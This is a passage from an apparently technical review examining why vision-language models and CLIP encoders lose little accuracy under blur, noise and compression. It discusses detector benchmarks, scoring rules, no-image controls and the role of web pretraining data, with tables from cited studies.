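The other four sets give between 88.6 and 89.1. The published scores differ by more than 30 points from set to set, yet the last column is almost constant, as expected if the sets contain similar real photographs. The same calculation gives 94.6 to 96.1 at the mildest blur and 95.0 to 97.1 at the mildest JPEG compression. It fails at the middle strength of blur, but six of C2P-CLIP's eight scores there are identical to those for the mildest blur, which looks like a copying mistake. Most likely, C2P-CLIP caught about as many degraded fakes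 as RAVID did, and the two are nearly level on all 19 sets.

Even a real gap would be weak evidence about VLMs, because nearly all of RAVID's accuracy depends on the encoder and on the labels of the neighbours it finds. When Keita and colleagues gave OpenFlamingo 13 labelled images chosen at random instead of by similarity, it scored 49.9%. Retrieval with a CLIP encoder that they had not adapted to the task gave 81.9% on clean images.

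### Moved thresholds and lost evidence

Moved thresholds do occur in this field, and a measure called AUC helps to identify them. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports both accuracy and AUC for C2P-CLIP on images from newer generators and from social networks. These are mainly natural shifts, although images from social networks have often also been compressed.

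On pictures from Facebook, C2P-CLIP's balanced accuracy was 53.8% and its AUC 81.6%, so it ranked fakes above real images fairly well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. On images from the generator FLUX.1-dev, both measures were 48%, so it ranked fakes no better than chance. Its balanced accuracy never fell below 47% across 26 such test sets, which is another reason to doubt the score of 1.2%.

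Small heads on frozen encoders can be much more stable than S2P. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, trained a linear classifier on CLIP features from 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. They tested it on images from 18 generators, before and after cropping, shrinking to 200 × 200 pixels and JPEG compression.

| Detector | AUC, original images | AUC, processed images |
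|---|---|---|
| Linear head on frozen CLIP | 89.8% | 78.1% |
| The same, with resized and compressed copies in training | 90.0% | 85.2% |
| Network trained on 180,000 real and 180,000 generated images, reliant on fine pixel traces | 84.2% | 70.8% |

The plain CLIP head lost 11.7 points, slightly less than the fully trained network's 13.4. Adding processed copies to the training images cut the head's loss to 4.8 points without changing the encoder. Baia and colleagues suggested the same remedy for S2P but did not try it. A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. On unprocessed images from commercial generators, the plain CLIP head had an AUC of 80.5% but an accuracy of only 52.6%.

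DINOv3, a newer encoder trained on images without any text, does better. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, trained a linear head on its frozen features. With training fakes from only Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector averaged an AUC of 98.8% on clean images from ten generators. JPEG compression and resizing changed its balanced accuracy little, even at a JPEG quality of 55. Strong blur or noise made it miss noticeably more fakes, while false alarms stayed close to zero. Because its errors ran in one direction, like LLaVA's on the privacy photographs, a different threshold might correct some of them. The detector was this stable without a language model or text, although its encoder, with 7 billion parameters, is as large as many VLMs.

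Accuracy depends heavily on the encoder. Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained linear heads on several frozen encoders, again with fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on nine sets of images collected online. The average balanced accuracy was 94.3% with DINOv3, 84.8% with Perception Encoder, which was trained on captioned images, and 61.3% with OpenCLIP.

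With Perception Encoder, a head made only from the text vectors for "AI generated" and "a real photo", with no training on labelled images, reached 86.5% on the online images, 1.7 points above the trained head. On four more conventional benchmarks, the trained head did better, with 95.2% against 93.9%. Starting from the text vectors and then training on labels gave the best result on both, 92.9% online and 96.5% on the benchmarks. The online images differ from the training set mainly in their generators and subjects, so these results are evidence about natural shifts more than about blur or noise.

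### Smaller losses, lower starting points and exceptions

The written answers of VLMs are less accurate on clean images in most of these comparisons, and the gap is sometimes much larger than on Pascal VOC. In Chandhok and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 named the right dog breed for 19.9% of clean images, while the encoder probe was right on 91.9%. For counting objects, the figures were 81.0% and 93.0%. Questions about position (left, right, above, below) were an exception, with 63.0% for the written answer and 50.2% for the probe. Chandhok and colleagues tested corruption only on the everyday objects of Pascal VOC, one of the tasks that VLMs handle best, so it is unknown whether the smaller loss also occurs on harder tasks.

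The pattern is weaker for other kinds of damage. Chandhok and colleagues reduced photographs to line drawings of their edges, and separately cut them into 16 tiles and shuffled the tiles. Both changes remove structure that common corruptions such as noise and blur mostly leave in place. LLaVA-1.5's encoder probe lost 15.6 points of accuracy on the line drawings and its written answers lost 14.9. On the shuffled images they lost 4.4 and 1.6. InstructBLIP's written answers lost more than its encoder probe, 9.9 points against 7.5 on the line drawings and 7.0 against 1.7 on the shuffled images.

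The clearest advantage for large VLMs is therefore narrow. In two independent tests on photographs of ordinary scenes and objects, LLaVA-1.5 lost less accuracy under noise than a small trained classifier. Under JPEG compression, S2P was as stable as the VLMs, and the head on DINOv3 held up well without a language model.

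## How much of the stability is insensitivity to the image?

VLMs may lose little accuracy under corruption because they make little use of the image. Blur cannot hurt a model that ignores the image entirely. Chandhok and colleagues interpret their own results along these lines. They argue that the written answer only appears more robust than the features behind it, because the effects of corruption reach the answer as poorly as other visual information does.

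### When weak use of the image protects an answer

Take a yes/no question, and let m be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". In a simplified model,

m = p + g·v,

where v is the evidence in the image features, g is the strength with which that evidence reaches the answer, and p is the pull of everything else, such as the wording of the question, the language prior or a habit of saying "yes". Corruption changes v to v + δ.

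If p is zero, the answer depends only on the sign of v. A model with g = 0.1 then changes its answer on exactly the same images as a model with g = 1, though its probabilities stay closer to 50%. Weak transmission therefore doesn't protect an answer by itself, but it does when p outweighs g·v both before and after the corruption, because the model gives its default answer both times. Such a model gives its default answer to many images and is wrong on those where the default is wrong.

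A readout can also make mistakes unrelated to image quality, such as confusing two similar breeds of dog. Corruption can't lower accuracy on images the readout already gets wrong, so these mistakes also shrink the accuracy loss.

Both mechanisms lower clean accuracy and the visual gain, which is the accuracy that the image adds. Corruption can't reduce a model's accuracy by more than this gain, unless the corrupted image makes the model less accurate than it would be with no image. Chandhok and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5 show how much this limit varies. In these tests, LLaVA-1.5's language model, Vicuna, answered the same questions without the image. Vicuna is an imperfect stand-in for LLaVA-1.5 with no image, because LLaVA's training also changed the language model.

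| Task | Encoder probe | LLaVA-1.5, written answer | Vicuna, no image | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8% | 90.2% | 8.7% | 81.5 points |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 34.6% | 7.7% | 26.9 points |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 19.9% | 11.6% | 8.3 points |
| Relative position | 50.2% | 63.0% | 25.6% | 37.4 points |

On dog breeds, the written answers could lose about 8 points before they were no better than answers without a picture, while the encoder probe could lose more than 80. A smaller loss for the written answers on that task would therefore be weak evidence of robustness. The corruption test used everyday objects, where the written answers could lose so many points that this limit hardly matters.

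### The explanation applied to four models

BLIP-2, whose written answers stayed at 38% accuracy under corruption, fits the sceptical account best. But corruption did change its features. The accuracy of the probe on its language model rose from 57.6% to about 65% under snow and defocus blur, and fell to about 54% or 55% under motion blur and the four kinds of noise. These gains and losses cancelled almost exactly, so the average stayed flat.

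For all four models, a rough calculation shows how much of the written answers' smaller loss of accuracy comes from answers that were already wrong. If corruption destroys the encoder's evidence for a random selection of the images that the probe classified correctly, the written answers lose only the images in that selection that they also got right. Their expected loss is the probe's loss multiplied by the ratio of their clean accuracy to the probe's.

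| Model | Loss of encoder probe | Written accuracy / probe accuracy, clean | Expected loss of written answer | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.8 | 0.39 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.7 | 0.71 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.0 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 7.6 | 0.97 | 7.4 | 6.8 |

Existing errors account for 1.7 of the 3.0 points by which BLIP-2's written answers did better than the probe, 0.8 of InstructBLIP's 2.2 points, and 0.4 of LLaVA-1.5's 3.2 points. These figures assume that corruption ruins a random selection of images, but the ruined images are probably hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5 may have failed on many of them already. To bring the expected loss down to 2.8 points, about half of the images that the probe newly misses would have to be among the 10% that LLaVA-1.5 gets wrong on clean photographs. Only an image-by-image comparison could settle this, and Chandhok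 and colleagues report averages.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that visual information has only a weak effect on the answer. They replaced the background of photographs with plain black or white, which removes distractions and makes the main object easier to recognise. LLaVA-NEXT's encoder probe gained almost 11 points, while its written answers gained about 5. The written answers had also lost less than the probe when the images were made worse.

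When the researchers masked the object with a silhouette and kept the background, written answers instead lost about twice as much as the encoder probes. LLaVA-NEXT's probe fell from 77.5% to 63.7%, while its written answers fell from 67.5% to 41.1%. InstructBLIP's probe lost 8.2 points and its written answers lost 18.3. A silhouette is a harsher and more selective change than noise or blur, but if written answers were simply insensitive to the image, they would have lost less here too.

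### Stability that comes from the scoring rule

VLMs write text, and the rule that turns the text into a decision can hide a change or create one. In the privacy study, Baia and colleagues counted unclear answers as "private". This rule applied to 7.07% of Phi-3.5-Vision's answers on clean photographs and 33.46% under the strongest Gaussian noise.

Under this rule, a model that gave only unclear answers would be credited with recognising every private photograph, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The problem is harder to detect when a model gives fewer unclear answers. On clean images, Phi-3.5-Vision was unclear about 17% of the private photographs and 4% of the public ones. Its uncertainty was therefore a weak sign of privacy, and the rule counted its unclear answers about private photographs as correct.

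For one private photograph, Phi-3.5-Vision's reply at first leaned towards "public", but the rule recorded it as private because it lacked the required "[Yes]" or "[No]". With more salt noise, the reply reached no decision and was again recorded as private, so the score stayed the same although the answer had changed. Baia and colleagues note that the rule makes Phi-3.5-Vision look more robust, and that the growing number of unclear answers shows its sensitivity to noise and lighting.

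LLaVA-1.5 always answered in the required format, so the rule did not affect it. Under corruption, its answers changed mostly from public to private, as the formula predicts when image evidence weakens and the default answer takes over. Baia and colleagues did not run the model without images, so we can't be certain that "private" is its default. A small test in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) shows such a drift more clearly. Researchers blacked out parts of the image and asked LLaVA 300 questions, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer.

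| Image | Accuracy | Correct on "yes" questions | Correct on "no" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Half replaced by noise | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| Half black | 88% | 78% | 99% |
| Three quarters black | 78% | 61% | 95% |
| None | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Without an image, LLaVA always answered "no". As the blacked-out area of the image grew, it missed more of the objects or facts that were there, but it stayed almost perfect on questions whose correct answer was "no". Testing only those questions would make blacking out the image look harmless.

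A scoring rule can also make a model look stable by marking nearly all of its answers wrong. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) showed street photographs to Qwen2-VL and asked whether it was safe to proceed. They darkened the photographs, added motion blur or covered part of the view, each at three severities, and counted every ambiguous reply as a failure. Qwen2-VL's error rate was 100% on clean images and between 98% and 100% on corrupted ones, so it counts as perfectly stable if stability is measured by accuracy drop. Only 2% to 22% of its replies contained a decision that the scoring program could read.

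In Cheng and Li's results, CLIP's error rate on the same safety question fell from 58% on clean images to 24% under medium motion blur. They attribute this apparent improvement to unstable judgements, since nothing suggests that blur made the streets easier to understand.

### Masked patches and wrong images

A model that relies more on its input image may lose more performance when parts of the image disappear. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UMM-JEPA* with two models built on the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model and the same type of vision encoder. The baseline, which they call Qwen-VL, learned only to answer questions about images and to continue text. UMM-JEPA also learned to predict an image's features from a caption and from coarser versions of the image.

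All tests used the same 300 questions. In one, the researchers set a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the image patches to zero before the encoder. In another, they replaced the image with one from a different question, resized so that the number of image tokens stayed the same.

| | Qwen-VL baseline | UMM-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact images | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| Loss with half the patches masked | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
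| Loss with the wrong image | 20.7 points | 24.3 points |
| Masking loss as a share of wrong-image loss | 11% | 30% |

The baseline seems far more robust to masking, but much of its accuracy did not depend on having the right image. With the wrong image, it still answered 44% of the questions correctly, about two thirds of its normal score. By this test, UMM-JEPA depended more on the specific image, and it also kept using the image tokens in later layers. Blocking the text's access to the image tokens after layer 16 of 28 lowered UMM-JEPA's score by 2.7 points and did not lower the baseline's.

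Zhou and colleagues say that the masking test is not a robustness result. UMM-JEPA's larger loss could mean that it uses the image more, that it copes worse with missing pixels, or both. The last row of the table suggests that greater use of the image explains only a small part of the difference. If masking destroyed the same share of image-dependent accuracy in both models, UMM-JEPA would have lost 2.3 × 24.3 / 20.7 = 2.7 points, but it lost 7.3. This estimate is rough, because a wrong image can mislead a model and the loss from masking may not be proportional to image-dependent accuracy. The sample is also small, and the 5-point gap between the models amounts to 15 questions. A small loss is therefore not proof of robustness, but a large loss may also have causes other than greater use of the image.

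### Stable answers with shifting probabilities

Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is right. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tracks the probabilities that 13 VLMs gave to each option of a multiple-choice question. Its test set, BENCH-C, applies 19 corruption types at five severities to 849 questions, giving 80,655 corrupted examples.

To build BENCH-C, Sui and colleagues started with about 4,000 questions from six benchmarks and ran three small VLMs on corrupted versions of each. The answers to most questions hardly varied. Some images were easy to read, and some questions needed little detail from the image. Both raise a benchmark's average stability. They dropped every question with no variation, then kept those with above-average scores for variation and for diversity of content. Because BENCH-C consists of questions where small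 models' answers varied, it overstates the loss from corruption on a typical question.

For each answer, Sui and colleagues calculate a calibration error,

C = |1 − p_top| if the answer is right, and C = p_top if it is wrong,

where p_top is the probability of the chosen option. If blur lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy does not change but C rises by 0.3. They also measure uncertainty S, the entropy of the option probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Their combined score is

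RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊,

where Δ is the change that corruption causes and [x]₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The last two terms penalise growing confidence with worse calibration, and growing hesitation with better calibration. Both are products of small numbers, so the first term usually dominates. A negative RAS means that the probabilities fit the correct answers less well than before.

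This measure is most useful where accuracy looks stable or even improves. The mildest severity raised accuracy in 28 combinations of model and corruption, and RAS was negative in all 28. For example, Falcon2-VLM's accuracy rose by 0.4 points under a mild elastic distortion, a net gain of three questions. But 69 questions went from wrong to right and 66 from right to wrong, so 16% of the questions switched between right and wrong. Answers that stayed the same could also weaken. Under heavy snow, mPLUG-Owl3's unchanged answers had RAS values from −0.128 to +0.071, depending on how their uncertainty and calibration had changed.

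RAS ranks the 13 models in nearly the same order as the accuracy drop does, so it adds little to the ranking. Both put Qwen2.5-VL last, and it was the most accurate model on clean images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy drop | Drop as a share of accuracy above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2% | 4.1 points | 40% |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1% | 4.0 points | 21% |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0% | 6.3 points | 19% |
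| Kimi-VL | 63.0% | 9.6 points | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 11.5 points | 28% |

Across all 13 models, clean accuracy and accuracy drop have a correlation of about 0.88. Sui and colleagues suggest that better models pick up fine detail, which corruption destroys, while weaker models rely on coarse features that survive it. Part of the trend arises because a model with little accuracy above chance can't lose much. If guessing is right 25% of the time, as with four options, the shares in the last column show no clear advantage for weak models, and Emu3-Chat has the second-smallest drop but the largest proportional loss.

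A model that ignored the image would keep the same probabilities under corruption, as well as the same answers. Average uncertainty rose in all 13 models, with increases ranging from 0.011 for Gemma3 to 0.071 for Qwen2.5-VL, so corruption affected the output of every model. When an answer stays the same but its probability falls, this suggests that the model favored it by a wide enough margin to keep it despite the corruption.

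### Runs without the image

The simplest control is to ask the same questions without the image. How much accuracy remains depends on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models correctly answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and 5% to 9% without it. In *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy on 960 questions ranged from 57% to 94% with the image and from 49% to 60% without it. A 3-point loss under blur would therefore be weaker evidence of robust vision on HumanVQA, where models get about half or more of the answers right without the image.

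A visual gain near zero has several possible causes. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test on which Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images, because the fixed layout of the options revealed the answer. On another task in the study, three models scored 0% with and without images, because they could not do the task at all. In both cases, corrupting the images would have left accuracy unchanged.

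Researchers can also remove the questions that a model answers correctly without the image, but the rule for doing so matters. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that at least one of five models was right without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46%. Some of those answers were luck, since five models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one correct answer 76% of the time. *HumanVQA* selects questions for each model separately and recalculates that model's results on the 317 to 498 questions it missed without the image. The same step would suit corruption tests, because a language prior could not keep the score high on the remaining questions.

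How the image is removed can also change the result. Some models accept text alone, but others need a picture, and *HumanVQA* gave those a uniform grey one. A model that has rarely seen such input may give the same answer every time, as LLaVA did with "no". Zhou and colleagues' wrong-image test keeps the input normal, but the wrong picture may contain evidence for a wrong option. In that case it lowers accuracy more than a missing image would, and the model seems to depend on the image more than it does.

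### The part that insensitivity does not explain

Two of the direct comparisons hold up against these controls, at least in part. On the privacy photographs, every image came with the same question, so a model that ignored the image would get a balanced accuracy of 50%. LLaVA-1.5 scored well above that and remained stable under Gaussian noise, so it was still using some information from the noisy images. Its tendency to answer "private" by default may have helped keep its accuracy stable on private photographs, but that tendency cannot explain how it distinguished them from public ones.

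On everyday objects, prior knowledge cannot explain why LLaVA-1.5's written answers lost less accuracy under corruption than the encoder probe, because most of their accuracy came from the image. Random errors explain little of the difference. The rest could arise if the images that LLaVA-1.5 already gets wrong tend to be the ones that corruption ruins. LLaVA-NEXT's results suggest this, because its written answers were closer in accuracy to the probe on clean images and its advantage under corruption was less than one point.

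LLaVA-NEXT with a 34-billion-parameter language model would make a better test. Its written answers were right on 97.0% of the clean objects and its encoder probe on 97.4%, so almost nothing was lost between the encoder and the answer. If its written answers also lost clearly less accuracy than the probe under noise and blur, poor transmission from the encoder to the answer could not explain the smaller loss. Chandhok and colleagues ran their corruption test only on the 7-billion version.

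## Does broader pretraining data explain the stability?

Insensitivity does not explain all of LLaVA-1.5's stability, so its image features may survive corruption better than S2P's do. The usual explanation is the difference in their pretraining data. S2P's encoder learned from photographs of scenes, while LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder learned from web images, which probably include sketches, paintings, thumbnails, and photographs that are blurred, dark or heavily compressed.

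Contrastive training could turn such variety into stability. Suppose the data contain an out-of-focus photograph captioned "our dog on the beach". Training moves the photograph's vector towards the caption's, as it does for sharp photographs with similar captions, so the vectors of sharp and blurred dog photographs end up close together. Blur then shifts the features less, and fewer answers flip, regardless of which readout is used.

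Broader pretraining data could explain the stability in two ways. The model may have trained on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, in which case the corruptions most common on the web should affect it least. Or the variety of the training images may give the encoder features that also hold up under corruptions absent from that data.

### The origin of the view

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP was so stable under natural shifts. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected test photographs, while CLIP models lose about 6. The researchers considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the training distribution (the kind of images), language supervision during training, the text prompts at test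 time, and the contrastive loss.

The number of images was ruled out as an explanation because Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tests the effect of language supervision using ImageNet-Captions, a dataset with both captions and class labels. It contains 463,622 Flickr images from the standard ImageNet training set, paired with the titles, descriptions and tags that users wrote. For 94% of the images, this text contains the name of the class. The researchers trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and the same image encoder with a linear head on the images and labels. On most natural shifts, the two models followed the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift,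 and neither came close to the effective robustness of the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Next the researchers changed the images and removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on it do show effective robustness. The researchers started from an encoder trained on these images alone with SimCLR, a method that matches differently altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

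Prompts and the contrastive loss had little effect. In over a hundred experiments, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering clean accuracy. Mixing a model's predictions with random guesses does the same, because the accuracy of random guesses doesn't fall under a shift. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images, without text, showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause, and that language helps only by making it easier to collect diverse images without consistent labels. Their experiments support the claim that the images matter, but are weaker evidence that diversity does, because the controlled comparisons used two image sources, ImageNet and YFCC, and the researchers did not measure how diverse either was. The researchers also deliberately excluded blur and noise to focus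 on shifts that resemble real data.

### More sources, or better ones?

If breadth itself produced the stability, a model trained on two web sources should be more stable than a model trained on either one alone. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this by training CLIP models on each of six sources and measuring their effective robustness on four natural distribution shifts. The sources were Flickr, the picture agency Shutterstock, Wikipedia, Reddit, and two collections from general web pages, LAION and Conceptual Captions.

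No source was best on every test. The Shutterstock models did best on sketches, and the Reddit models did best on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and settings. Mixing sources did not combine their strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million Flickr pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs fell between the two models trained on 15 million pairs from a single source, and using all 30 million pairs did not change this. As the proportions changed, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of a Flickr model and a LAION model gave the same result as training one model on the mixture.

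The effect of web data on stability under corruption may depend on where the data comes from. A source can improve recognition of sketches without improving recognition of objects from unusual viewpoints, so it may also do nothing for noisy images.

Feuer and colleagues reached higher accuracies by restricting the task to 100 ImageNet classes. Their dataset, JANuS, combines images of these classes from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC, with both labels and captions. The table shows results for ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers they trained from scratch. Shifted accuracy is the average accuracy over four natural shifts.

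| Training data | Images, roughly | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.12 million | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| The same plus OpenImages | 0.24 million | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| The same 100 classes plus LAION | 0.48 million | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS plus more of YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
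| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

The JANuS model beat the ImageNet model by 15 points under natural shifts, although it had the same number of training images and was less accurate on clean images. Training on ten times as many images from ImageNet's larger version did not close the gap. This fits the results on mixtures, since adding web images to ImageNet moves a model away from a narrow source, while mixing two web sources only averages them. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the JANuS images all show the 100 tested classes, while the ImageNet model's images were spread over 1,000. The JANuS model therefore also saw far more examples of the tested classes.

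Models trained with CLIP's loss were never more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same data, and at larger scales they were less robust. The classifier trained on 2.4 million images was about as accurate and robust on these classes as a CLIP model with the same type of encoder and 400 million training pairs. Feuer and colleagues also surveyed over 650 public models and found some signs that language-trained models may have an advantage above 400 million images, where few comparable classifiers exist.

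The survey also shows that data is not the only cause. On sketches, the old network VGG-16 scored 25% and the newer VOLO-D5 scored 55%, though both trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images.

### Removing the look-alikes

Web data might help simply because the training set may contain the test images or near-copies of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION's 400 million images include near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches. ImageNet's own training set includes near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in LAION and 35% of those whose closest match was distant.

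To see how much this mattered, they removed the look-alikes and retrained. They started with 200 million LAION images combined with ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, using the cosine similarity between CLIP's image vectors, and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch. The remaining data were therefore no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet is.

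Deleting these 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, while clean accuracy barely changed. An ImageNet classifier with the same clean accuracy would get about 14% on the sketches. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

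However, the procedure still leaves the model exposed to sketches. It deletes a sketch of a dog that closely resembles a test image but keeps sketches of other animals and objects, from which a model may learn how sketches look in general. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that their analysis does not measure accuracy on truly unfamiliar images, because nobody can cleanly separate all sketches from other images. Blurred or noisy images would be easier to separate, since software can estimate blur and noise. Removing all of them from LAION and retraining CLIP would directly test whether exposure to such images explains its stability under corruption.

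### Contrastive models on corrupted images

CLIP does well on the natural shifts covered so far but much worse on ImageNet-C. *BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP zero-shot on all 15 corruption types and found a noticeable loss for most of them even at severity 1. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7% on clean images to an average of 24.5% at severity 5. On CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 37.9% under the strongest Gaussian noise.

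In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tested a CLIP model of the same size, trained on LAION, on natural shifts and corruptions together. They also measured the uniformity loss of the image vectors, which is low when the vectors are spread out evenly and retain more information about their images.

| Test images | Accuracy | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 67.0% | 0.51 |
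| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 74.4% | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong) | 32.9% | 0.54 |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 0.60 |
| JPEG compression | 36.8% | 0.63 |
| Defocus blur | 28.2% | 0.68 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 11.8% | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.0% | 0.86 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 23.1% | 0.72 |

ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which makes it easier, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with the others. The last column shows that natural shifts leave the vectors about as evenly spread as clean photographs do. The vectors stay distinct even on ImageNet-A, where the model gets two thirds of the images wrong. Corruption pushes the vectors closer together, and noise does so most. Under heavy noise, pictures of different things get such similar vectors that no choice of prompt can separate them. Averaging 80 prompts raised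 the mean accuracy under corruption by less than one point, and prompts that named the corruption lowered it slightly.

These tests compare CLIP's accuracy on clean and corrupted images. They refute the strong claim that broad web data make corruption harmless. They do not show that CLIP loses more than an ordinary classifier that is right on 67% of clean images, because neither test measures how much accuracy that classifier loses.

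The losses are also far larger than the 6 points that the probe on LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder lost on everyday objects in Chandhok and colleagues' tests. The severities may differ, and that probe had trained on labels, but the task probably accounts for much of the gap. Choosing among 1,000 classes, many of them breeds and species, requires fine detail, which corruption destroys before it destroys an object's outline. CLIP's 6% accuracy under Gaussian noise is still sixty times better than chance, and the information that survives may be enough to answer a yes/no question about privacy. Broad pretraining could therefore contribute to LLaVA's stability on that task even though the encoder fails on ImageNet-C.

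### Does the frequency of damage predict stability?

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar corruptions, because web data already contain them. They searched LAION-400M for the names of the corruptions and related terms and easily found similar images for every family (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), but did not count them. Maharana and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that CLIP fails because its pretraining did not prepare the encoder for such corruptions. Both may be right if corrupted images are present in the pretraining data but rare, or much less corrupted than those at severity 5 in ImageNet-C.

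The accuracies in the table above partly fit the idea that CLIP is more stable under corruptions it saw in pretraining. People often post overexposed and compressed pictures, and CLIP does best under brightness changes and JPEG compression. Heavy Gaussian noise and frosted glass are presumably rarer, and CLIP does badly on both. But the noise may also destroy more of the picture than the compression does. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how much accuracy each corruption takes from a classifier that had never seen any of them.

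A related question is whether models learn to tell kinds of damage apart. *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models* (Udandarao, Burg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could name the type of an image, such as blurred or noisy, rather than its subject. Making contrastive models larger helped only marginally, and the largest generative models tested did markedly worse. After analysing the pretraining data, Udandarao and colleagues added information about image type to the captions used in fine-tuning, and performance improved considerably. This suggests that captions on the web seldom mention such properties. These results concern naming, though, and a model needn't be able to name blur to recognise a blurred dog, since an encoder that had learned to ignore blur completely could not name it at all.

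### Damage that the web does not contain

If exposure during training fully explained the stability, models trained on web data should fail on distortions that do not occur there. Li and colleagues designed six distortions to test this and applied them to ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. One distortion, a mosaic, replaces the tiles of the image with small pictures of similar colour. Another, a luminance checkerboard, makes neighbouring squares differ sharply in brightness.

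Besides the search, the researchers use two measurements to show that these distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C. Their 58 models reached a plateau on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but scored lower on the new set, with widely varying results. The distance between the image features of LAION and those of the test set, measured with a CLIP encoder, was about 70 for the new set and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The difference in scores is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because the researchers made the new set hard on purpose, setting the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a medium-sized model could only guess. Many of the models had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their scores do not reflect web data alone.

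In a more informative experiment, Li and colleagues took a large model already trained on LAION-2B and then ImageNet, and trained it on over 336,000 images with the new distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
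| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted photographs | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The second column shows how much exposure can help. After training on the exact distortions, the model gained between 10 and 43 points and lost almost no accuracy on clean images. But it saw many distorted images with correct labels, and a model would learn much less from stray damaged pictures with loose captions in a web collection.

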